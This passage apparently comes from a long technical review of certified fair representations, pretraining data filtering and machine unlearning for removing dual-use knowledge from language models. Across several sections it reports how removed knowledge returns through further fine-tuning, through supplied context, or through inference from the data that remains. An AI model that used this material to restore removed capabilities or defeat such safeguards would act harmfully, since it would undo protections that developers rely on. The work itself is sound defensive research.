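Suppose a representation assigns three codes to 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 and to 40%, 30% and 30% of group 1. Then b = ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.55, and no classifier based on the codes can create a gap above 0.10.

The bureau knows these shares only from a sample, so FARE adds a margin for sampling error to get a limit that holds with 95% confidence. If half of the 1,000 sampled people in a cell belong to group 0, the true share is probably between 47% and 53%. With 100 people, the range is about 40% to 60%. Using more cells preserves more information about each person but leaves fewer people in each cell, which raises the certified limit. Jovanović and colleagues measured this trade-off at different settings.

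| Emphasis in training | Most cells allowed | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

Lowering the certified limit from 0.303 to 0.082 cost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and lowering it to 0.028 cost 7.7 points.

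On a large set of health records, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on one encoder's codes reached 79.3% accuracy. Its measured fairness gap was 0.262, and the certified limit was 0.391. The team then trained 24 more classifiers on the same codes, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some exceeded the measured gap, but all stayed below the certified limit.

The limits were less useful for tasks the encoder had not been trained for. On five such tasks, when the team chose the most accurate encoder with a measured gap of at most 0.20, the certified limits were between 0.48 and 0.73. On three of the tasks, other encoders lowered the limit to 0.12 but were 3.7 to 4.9 points less accurate.

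### Choosing the limit in advance

A regulator may prefer to set the limit first and have the bureau look for an encoder that meets it. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) presents a method for this called FRG. The user chooses a maximum gap and a level of confidence, and the method returns either an encoder or "no solution found".

The 2023 version limited the mutual information between Z and A. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 with 90% confidence on the Adult data, it had to keep that information below about 0.0044. The measured gaps were close to zero, so this limit was much stricter than necessary, and predictions of income were relatively poor. Luo's team could restore useful predictions by relaxing the limit, but then the formal guarantee no longer held.

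Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, replaced the information limit with a test against an adversary. FRG now works in three steps:

1. It trains a candidate encoder on most of the data, while estimating whether the candidate will pass the final test.
2. It freezes the candidate and trains an adversary to predict A from Z.
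3. It measures the gap that the adversary creates on data set aside for this purpose, and adds a margin for sampling error. If the total is within the user's limit, it returns the encoder.

Luo and colleagues ran the method 20 times at each setting on three datasets. It kept the gap within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. FARE also met the limits reliably, but its certificates were often several times higher than the chosen limit.

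These results are encouraging, but 20 runs are too few to confirm a 90% guarantee. A method that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 9% chance of failing at most twice in 20 runs. The theory also assumes the best possible adversary, but FRG uses a trained one, which may miss some leakage, as Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries did. FARE's certificates are looser, but they do not depend on an adversary.

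### What voids a certificate

All these guarantees assume that future applicants come from the same population as the bureau's sample. A certificate for demographic parity remains valid when the same people are assessed for a new task, because the calculation doesn't use the task label, but it is no longer valid if who belongs to each group changes.

The damage from a small change is limited, however. If the certified limit is T, and a share d₀ of group 0 and a share d₁ of group 1 is replaced by different people, the gap can be at most:

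T + d₀ + d₁

With a limit of 0.10 and 5% of each group replaced, the gap cannot exceed 0.20. A bureau could use this formula to decide when it needs a new certificate, if it can estimate how much the population has changed. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, the results got somewhat worse.

The guarantee also depends on statistical assumptions. FRG's experiments used Student's t-test, which needs a sample large enough for averages to follow a normal distribution. FRG stops after one failed test, because repeated attempts would raise the chance that an unfair encoder passes by luck. If ten unfair candidates each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. For the same reason, a bureau cannot calculate 95% certificates for many encoders, publish only the lowest, and still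 claim 95% confidence.

A certificate also covers only one definition of fairness. Jovanović and colleagues can certify equalized odds by repeating the same calculation for each group of people who share a task label. The bureau then needs those labels, and the certificate applies only to that task. In their tests on the health records, the certified limits for equalized odds became much looser at high accuracy.

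Finally, a certificate covers decisions based on Z alone. A bank usually has its own records on applicants and can combine them with the bureau's codes. Even if neither source reveals anything about an applicant's group by itself, the two together may identify every applicant's group, as in the example of the two yes/no entries.

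## Keeping knowledge out of language models by filtering training data

Some knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. Some of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine would also help someone make a biological weapon, and the skills that protect a computer network also help to attack one. Data filtering is the most direct way to keep the most dangerous parts of this dual-use knowledge out of a language model. It removes text on a topic before training, so the model never learns from it.

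This task differs from the credit bureau's in a major way, because a protected attribute is a property of each new input and a network can compute it from that input. Glocker's team could partly predict race from X-rays even through a network with random weights, because the information was in the picture. A question about someone's phone number doesn't contain the number, so a language model can answer correctly only if its weights store the number, the rest of the prompt includes it, or the model can derive it from other information it has.

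Filtering can remove a specific fact far more thoroughly than an encoder can hide an attribute, as long as neither the prompt nor the remaining training data gives the fact away. A model with no information about a ten-digit number would almost never guess it, because there are ten billion possible values, whereas someone guessing which of two equally sized groups a person belongs to is right half the time before seeing any data.

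### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a complete filter and its results. They wanted a model that knew nothing about biology relevant to weapons. To avoid working with hazardous material, they used a harmless stand-in, the topics covered by a public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio. Their filter worked in five steps:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these topics to make a blocklist.
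2. A program searched every training document for the terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scored each remaining document for how likely it was to contain the unwanted material.
4. The program dropped the documents that scored above a chosen threshold and kept the rest.
5. The team trained a new model from scratch on what was left, repeating some of it so that the model saw as much text as an unfiltered one.

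The filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, largely because the classifier processed only about one document in twelve.

The threshold sets a trade-off between missing harmful text and discarding useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's filter could find 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. O'Brien's team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Its strongest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

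### Two tests of document filtering

O'Brien's team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, the test used to compare the models, when random guessing would score 25%. Before comparing them, the team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

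The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, as intended, though some safeguards applied after training lowered the score further. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

More importantly, the filtered models substantially resisted relearning when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can continue its training, and earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text brought back none of the removed knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful topics.

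The protection is modest in absolute terms, since 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for that much training would cost less than $100. O'Brien's team expects suitable text to be scarcer than computing, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much this scarcity would slow down someone seeking more dangerous material.

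Anthropic published a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Relative to the 25% that guessing would score, the reduction was:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

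The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Its scores on harmless tests, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment had little room to show a large effect.

Chen's team also compared six ways of detecting harmful text. A large language model with written instructions did best on a set of artificial test documents. But when the team used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the harmful score of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. The team suspects that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A classifier's accuracy is therefore no substitute for training a model on the filtered data and testing what it knows.

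### When the prompt supplies the information

Filtering training data doesn't limit what users later give the model to read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. When the summary was in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. A model that can search the web could find such a passage itself.

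A fairness certificate has a similar gap, since it covers decisions based on the bureau's codes but not those based on records the bank already has. How much the gap matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien's team points out that someone with a search tool could also read the passage without a model.

Circuit breaking stopped models from answering even when the summary was in the prompt, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood further training and a helpful prompt used together.

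A company that runs a model on its own servers could use this weakness to its advantage by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database and giving the model access to it only for trusted users.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Dropping whole documents is crude, because a few sentences can teach a model something unrelated to the rest of the page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. As a harmless test case, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

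The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program. In one version, the model still received the medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. A stricter version also replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

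slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with the stricter form of token filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Its scores on two medical exams were close to chance, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Among the other subjects, only biology scores dropped, and the drop was slight.

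The slowdown grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They suggest that small models improve mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can learn from almost any text. Larger models have already learned this, so more of their improvement on a topic must come from text about that topic. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

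In a further experiment, Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A filtered model can therefore represent an attribute of a question, such as its being medical, without containing the facts needed to answer it.

Token filtering made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, models with the stricter token filter declined these questions twice as often as unfiltered models, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. Document filtering worked less well, because models trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Probes on filtered models were also poor at separating neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules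 for different parts of a removed subject.

### When the filter misses some of the text

A model still learns from every document or token that the filter misses. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold partly made up for a poor classifier, but the model also learned less about other subjects.

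Shilov and colleagues developed a method that tolerates such errors better, called selective gradient masking. It keeps the unwanted text but confines what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, which the developer later deletes. In their main experiment, each layer set aside one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. Training then treated text in three ways, depending on its label:

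- Text labelled as on the topic changed only the reserved part, because the method set the gradients for all other weights to zero.
- For text labelled as off the topic, the method switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- Text without a confident label trained the whole network normally.

After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

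The method can cope with missed text because the reserved weights come to specialise in the topic. Once they handle most of it, unlabelled text on the topic mainly changes those weights too. Shilov's team tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The finished model instead predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

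A test on Wikipedia was more realistic, because articles on medicine or chemistry often contain some biology. Shilov's team compared its method, gradient masking, with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For any given level of general knowledge, gradient masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It also slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. The team then retrained the models on biology to see how quickly they caught up with an unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens with either gradient masking or the broad filter, 85 million with the narrow filter, and only 13 million with a method applied after training.

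Roland's team extended the idea to several subjects at once by giving a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model, and different users can receive different versions. With complete labels, switching off a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering did.

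When half the labels were missing, the modules did much better than filtering. Roland and colleagues calculated what share of an unfiltered model's training would give the same result on the removed subjects. The share was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for modules, where 1 would mean that removal had no effect. The researchers caution that clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted subject overlaps heavily with one the developer wants to keep.

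### How much training brings the knowledge back

Relearning a filtered topic doesn't take an enormous amount of training, despite the 7,000-fold slowdown, because the model already knows the language and many neighbouring subjects, and someone who retrains it can train it entirely on text about that topic.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder by adding active suppression to document filtering. They removed the documents that were most strongly medical, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical quarter of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it. To measure relearning, they counted how many tokens of medical articles a model with about a billion parameters needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

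| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 13.5 times at 521 million and 20 times at a billion. Suppression barely affected how well the models predicted general text, but it made their answers to biology questions somewhat worse than filtering alone did.

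Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training, and every method in the comparison eventually failed. The 20-fold advantage also depends on the measure, since the suppressed and token-filtered models did about equally well on medical test questions after longer retraining.

Relearning took between 0.1 million and about 300 million tokens in these studies. The studies used different models, subjects and tests, so a figure from one is a poor guide to another. A model can probably get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about their content. That may be one reason Glarou and Jaggi's figures are so much lower than O'Brien's.

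### Deriving what was removed from what remains

Even a perfect filter leaves text on related subjects, and a model might work out the missing knowledge from it. Let F be the removed fact and R the remaining training data. The uncertainty that remains about F is:

H(F | R) = H(F) − I(F; R)

A random ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits of information. If a developer removes the number from the training data, but other documents reveal the owner's city and the city determines the first three digits, the remaining data still supply 10 of those bits. The other 23 leave ten million possibilities, which reasoning cannot narrow down. By contrast, any model that can multiply would still produce 17 × 24 = 408 even if the developer deleted every sentence that states it.

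General principles are closer to the multiplication, since they often follow from other principles and textbooks in many fields explain them. Arbitrary details, which someone had to choose or measure, are closer to the phone number. Much technical knowledge lies in between, where principles narrow the possibilities but only an experiment or a written record can show which one is correct.

The best-known demonstration of such inference is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which trained a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning. Three distances are usually enough to fix a point on a map, so the training data still determined the answer without the city's name, just as other columns can reveal race after the race column is deleted.

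But the experiment shows less than its result may suggest, because the model already knew where Paris was. It inferred which known city an unfamiliar label referred to, and did not reconstruct facts about a city missing from its earlier training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related findings, including models that could infer what behaviour their training was meant to produce.

Behaviour seems to spread more easily than facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model learned to give 19th-century bird names and then generally acted as if it were living in that century. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference, even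 though the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally required both models to have the same starting weights.

A filter for words about owls would find nothing in those lists. But the numbers passed on a preference, which is different from recovering a deleted fact. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why removing toxic text has protected models less reliably than removing scientific text. A model can be rude using ordinary words it learned elsewhere, while a precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents.

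In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues provided some of the most direct evidence on filtering out scientific knowledge. They studied protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences much as other models fill in missing words. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, they compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements.

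| Proteins in the test | Gain in correlation with size, unfiltered | Gain in correlation with size, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got about 36% of the improvement on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) without training on any viral proteins, presumably by learning rules that hold for proteins in general. Filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a protein keeps its shape than to predictions of how well a virus functions. This fits the distinction between principles and details, because the forces that hold a protein together are the same in every organism.

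When the team removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those families and did not readily generalize to them from the remaining ones. But further training on permitted data (laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins) closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

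Restoring the removed sequences themselves reversed almost all of the loss and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Maiwald's team trained each model only once and tested the models' predictions about proteins, not their ability to cause harm.

Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reaches a less favourable conclusion. In its tests, some of the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep out of biological models came back with little effort, and some had been there all along. This may be partly because these models take a biological sequence as input. If a trait depends on the sequence, a probe may be able to compute it from that input, as Gichoya's networks computed race from an X-ray. A question typed into a chatbot usually contains much less of the information needed to answer it.

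The filtered language models in these studies had at most 6.9 billion parameters and reasoned far less well than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model could probably derive more of the principles that a filter removed, but it could derive a measured value only if it could calculate it from other information. Filtering is therefore likely to remain more effective against details than against principles. Filtering details also interferes less with legitimate users, who most often need the principles.

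### What developers have disclosed

Several large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have said that they filter training data for harmful content. OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), specifically mentions removing "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien's team found that none of these public statements gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Stella Biderman, a member of the team, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about their training data because of competition and copyright.

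Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

Disclosure also matters because censors can use the same methods. *Position* (2026) argues that keyword filters can easily remove particular facts or historical events, while filters based on language models can also remove viewpoints and abstract ideas. Someone who alters a public dataset can influence models built by other developers, who may not know that anything is missing.

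## Removing knowledge from a trained language model

Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot help a developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model, except by starting again. Unlearning is the cheaper alternative. It briefly continues the training of the existing model, with an objective that makes the model worse on one collection of text, the forget set, and keeps its behaviour unchanged on another, the retain set:

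L = L_forget + α × L_retain

If α is too small, the model loses general ability, and if it is too large, the model forgets very little.

The choice of text matters as much as the unlearning objective. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test questions used in much of the filtering research, took its biology forget set from scientific papers on the hazardous topics. Its team also collected text on related subjects to retain, but got better results by retaining general Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the forget set could reteach the model the removed knowledge. As a result, the objective does not directly protect knowledge of harmless biology.

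### Three unlearning objectives

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. A language model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. Training normally lowers this loss, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. With a retain term added, the method is called gradient difference:

L = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The minus sign has the same effect as the gradient reversal layer in adversarial training. However, the loss has no upper limit, so the objective has no natural stopping point. If the answer to a question is a year between 1901 and 2000, a model with no information would give the right year a probability of about 1%, a loss of 4.6. Gradient ascent can continue until the probability is 0.01% and the loss is 9.2, but a model can consistently give the right year such a low probability only if it still has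 information about which year is right.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's representations instead. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its objective as:

L = E ‖h(x_F) − c u‖² + α E ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here h(x) is the representation of a text at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the original model's representation of the same text. The direction u is random but fixed in advance, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The first term pushes the representation of every text in the forget set towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the representations of retained texts close to the originals. Dang and colleagues show mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

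Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, wanted a target that would still produce readable text. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), runs the original model on each text three times: once as it stands, once after an introduction that attributes the text to an expert, and once after one that attributes it to a novice. The target probability of each next token x is:

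P_target(x) ∝ P(x) × [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

Suppose only two next words are possible. The original model gives the technically correct one a probability of 60%, which rises to 80% after the expert introduction and falls to 30% after the novice one. With η = 1, the correct word gets a score of 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.225 and the other gets 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.2 = 1.4, so after normalizing, the target probability of the correct word is 14%. With η = 2 it is 2%. ELM trains a small set of added weights in the early layers to match these targets, while a retain term keeps predictions on other text unchanged. Smaller models also need a third term to keep their writing fluent.

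Gandikota and colleagues compared the methods on WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
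| Llama3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |

On Zephyr, the two methods did about equally well on the questions, but ELM's text about the erased topics was much more fluent. Linear probes on Zephyr's representations did little better than chance after either method. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM also damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

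### Passing the test used in training

These scores resemble the adversary's 49% in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, where a new probe still recovered race. That experiment trained the encoder against one adversary, and unlearning likewise trains a model on one objective and one collection of text. A low score could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer produces it when asked this kind of question.

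A new probe is also a weaker check on unlearning than on fair representations, because it reads what the model computes from a question, while the knowledge is stored in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes on RMU models score poorly even though researchers have recovered the supposedly removed knowledge from them by other means.

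Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can behave as if it never learned something without having fully lost the knowledge. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two almost agreed. Judged by its outputs, the first model had forgotten Korean. But when the team trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the first model learned Korean much faster than the oracle.

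A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Since both copies behaved alike before the test, the difference in speed must have come from what remained in the first copy's weights. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

The result also suggests a remedy of unlearning first and then training a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. Lee's team reduced the computing this takes by starting from a copy of the unlearned model with its weights shrunk and mixed with random noise. At the strongest setting, on the language and arithmetic tasks, the new model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data. Producing it took 60% to 80% as much computing as training on the filtered data, which is still far more than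 ordinary unlearning takes.

### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Deeb and Roger begin with a definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. This is the condition I(Z; A) = 0, with the weights in place of the representation Z.

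Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test:

1. They collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. They retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, a set called T.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth, called V.

Since the facts in T do not help a model infer those in V, a retrained model that answers questions about V better than chance must be using information that was still in its weights. The test works because many removal methods seem to train a general tendency not to answer. Retraining on T reverses that tendency, so the model can again answer questions about V as well as T.

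They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The facts came from four sources: historical dates, general-knowledge questions, WMDP questions with overlapping items taken out, and invented birthdays that the team first taught to the model. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at settings that cost no more than 5% of the accuracy on retained questions. The main measure was:

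recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model / accuracy on V of the original model, both after retraining on T

Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on the three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%, retraining recovered most of the historical dates.

The results differed for the invented birthdays, whose recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts taught in a short extra round of training are stored less deeply and are therefore easier to remove. This matters because much unlearning research uses such facts. The popular TOFU benchmark, for example, involves teaching a model about fictitious authors and then trying to make it forget some of those authors.

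Failing to recover the facts would not prove that they are gone, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass the test. To see how sensitive the test is, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays in a model by storing them in the first half of its layers and applying unlearning only to the second half. The model's accuracy on these birthdays was 35%, and the test raised it to 83%. The test also needs independent facts, so it cannot check whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

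### When retraining teaches something new

A retrained model might also do better because the retraining taught it something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so had never encountered its fictitious authors. After they trained the model on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, it improved significantly on questions about the others. The questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess.

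Feng's team found that forgotten answers tended to return after fewer examples when the retraining text had the same format as the forget set. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on text with similar sentence structure restored more of the forgotten material than retraining on text about the same topic.

The remedy is to put a model that never learned the facts through the same retraining. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays, and the control scored at most 31.2%. Their recovery rate does not subtract this baseline, but a measure that does is easy to construct:

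share recovered = (unlearned − never trained) / (original − never trained)

Suppose that after retraining, the original model scores 75%, the unlearned model 66% and the never-trained model 31%. The recovery rate is 88%, but the share recovered is 80% once the never-trained model's score is subtracted from the other two. This correction changes the main result only slightly, but it matters much more for the birthdays. If the original model scores close to 100% on those, a recovery rate of 35% is a share of only about 5%, so gradient difference and training on wrong answers would have removed nearly everything the test could detect.

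### Retraining tests in 2026

RMU continues to do badly when models are retrained. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy they regained on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points, and an adaptive variant from Dang's team regained 30. Some other models regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. Resistance to retraining is therefore good evidence of unlearning only if the model still works.

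Newer methods do better, but they still don't match a model that never saw the data. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed relearning on TOFU more than gradient ascent did, but less than full retraining without the forget set. In *BLADE* (2026), one pass of training on the TOFU forget set reversed some of the forgetting achieved by both the new method and its closest competitor. These results are more discouraging than they look, because TOFU uses recently taught facts, the kind Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

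The best result comes from *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which updates each weight matrix as a whole rather than entry by entry. The paper retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how easily a short opening could make them complete the removed answers. With negative preference optimization, an objective that lowers the probability of the forget set relative to the original model, the unlearned model stayed close to a model never trained on the forget set throughout retraining. With RMU, the removed answers came back more strongly, although the whole-matrix update reduced the rebound. By comparison, O'Brien's filtered models resisted retraining for 10,000 steps.

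### When wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap

Even a method that removes everything in the forget set may take related knowledge with it. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, explain why RMU is prone to this, using HSIC, the measure of dependence that Obliviator uses to hide gender. A model can recite a memorised text only if its representation Z of the words so far carries information about the next word. Their method, PINT, therefore lowers the HSIC between Z and the next word on the forget set. They also prove that:

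HSIC(Z, next word) ≤ C × L_RMU

L_RMU is RMU's loss on the forget set, calculated at the last layer, and C depends on the batch of text and on how HSIC measures similarity. Whenever RMU's loss is small, so is the dependence. But RMU reduces the dependence by moving every representation to the same point, much as the constant output in the loan example hid the protected attribute along with everything else. PINT allows representations to differ, as long as the differences do not help predict the next word.

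To compare RMU and PINT, Shkabrii's team taught a model the occupation and university subject of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them with each method. Both methods reduced accuracy on those occupations almost to the level of guessing. Accuracy on the same people's university subjects fell from 99% to 19% with RMU and to 97% with PINT. A linear probe also recovered fewer forgotten words from the model's representations after PINT than after any other method, but, as with RMU, a failed probe doesn't show that the information is gone from the weights.

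Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, borrows from linear concept erasure. The method finds the directions that a layer uses for harmless questions about a dual-use subject, then restricts the unlearning update to the remaining directions. If V is a matrix whose columns are those harmless directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the update ΔW becomes:

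ΔW (I − V Vᵀ)

The update cannot affect a representation made up only of harmless directions, because multiplying such a representation by I − V Vᵀ gives zero. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, 8% of the dimensions on average captured 95% of the variation in harmless questions, which left most of the dimensions available for unlearning.

The method protected harmless knowledge better than it removed hazardous knowledge. One version kept accuracy on matched harmless questions at 99.6% or more, but lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1% on one model and from 38.4% to 31.5% on another. A second version reduced the share of hazardous requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 22.5% to 3.9%, but reduced Gemma-3-4B's only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both versions resisted recovery over 100 steps of retraining, though in some cases unlearning had removed little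 that could be recovered.

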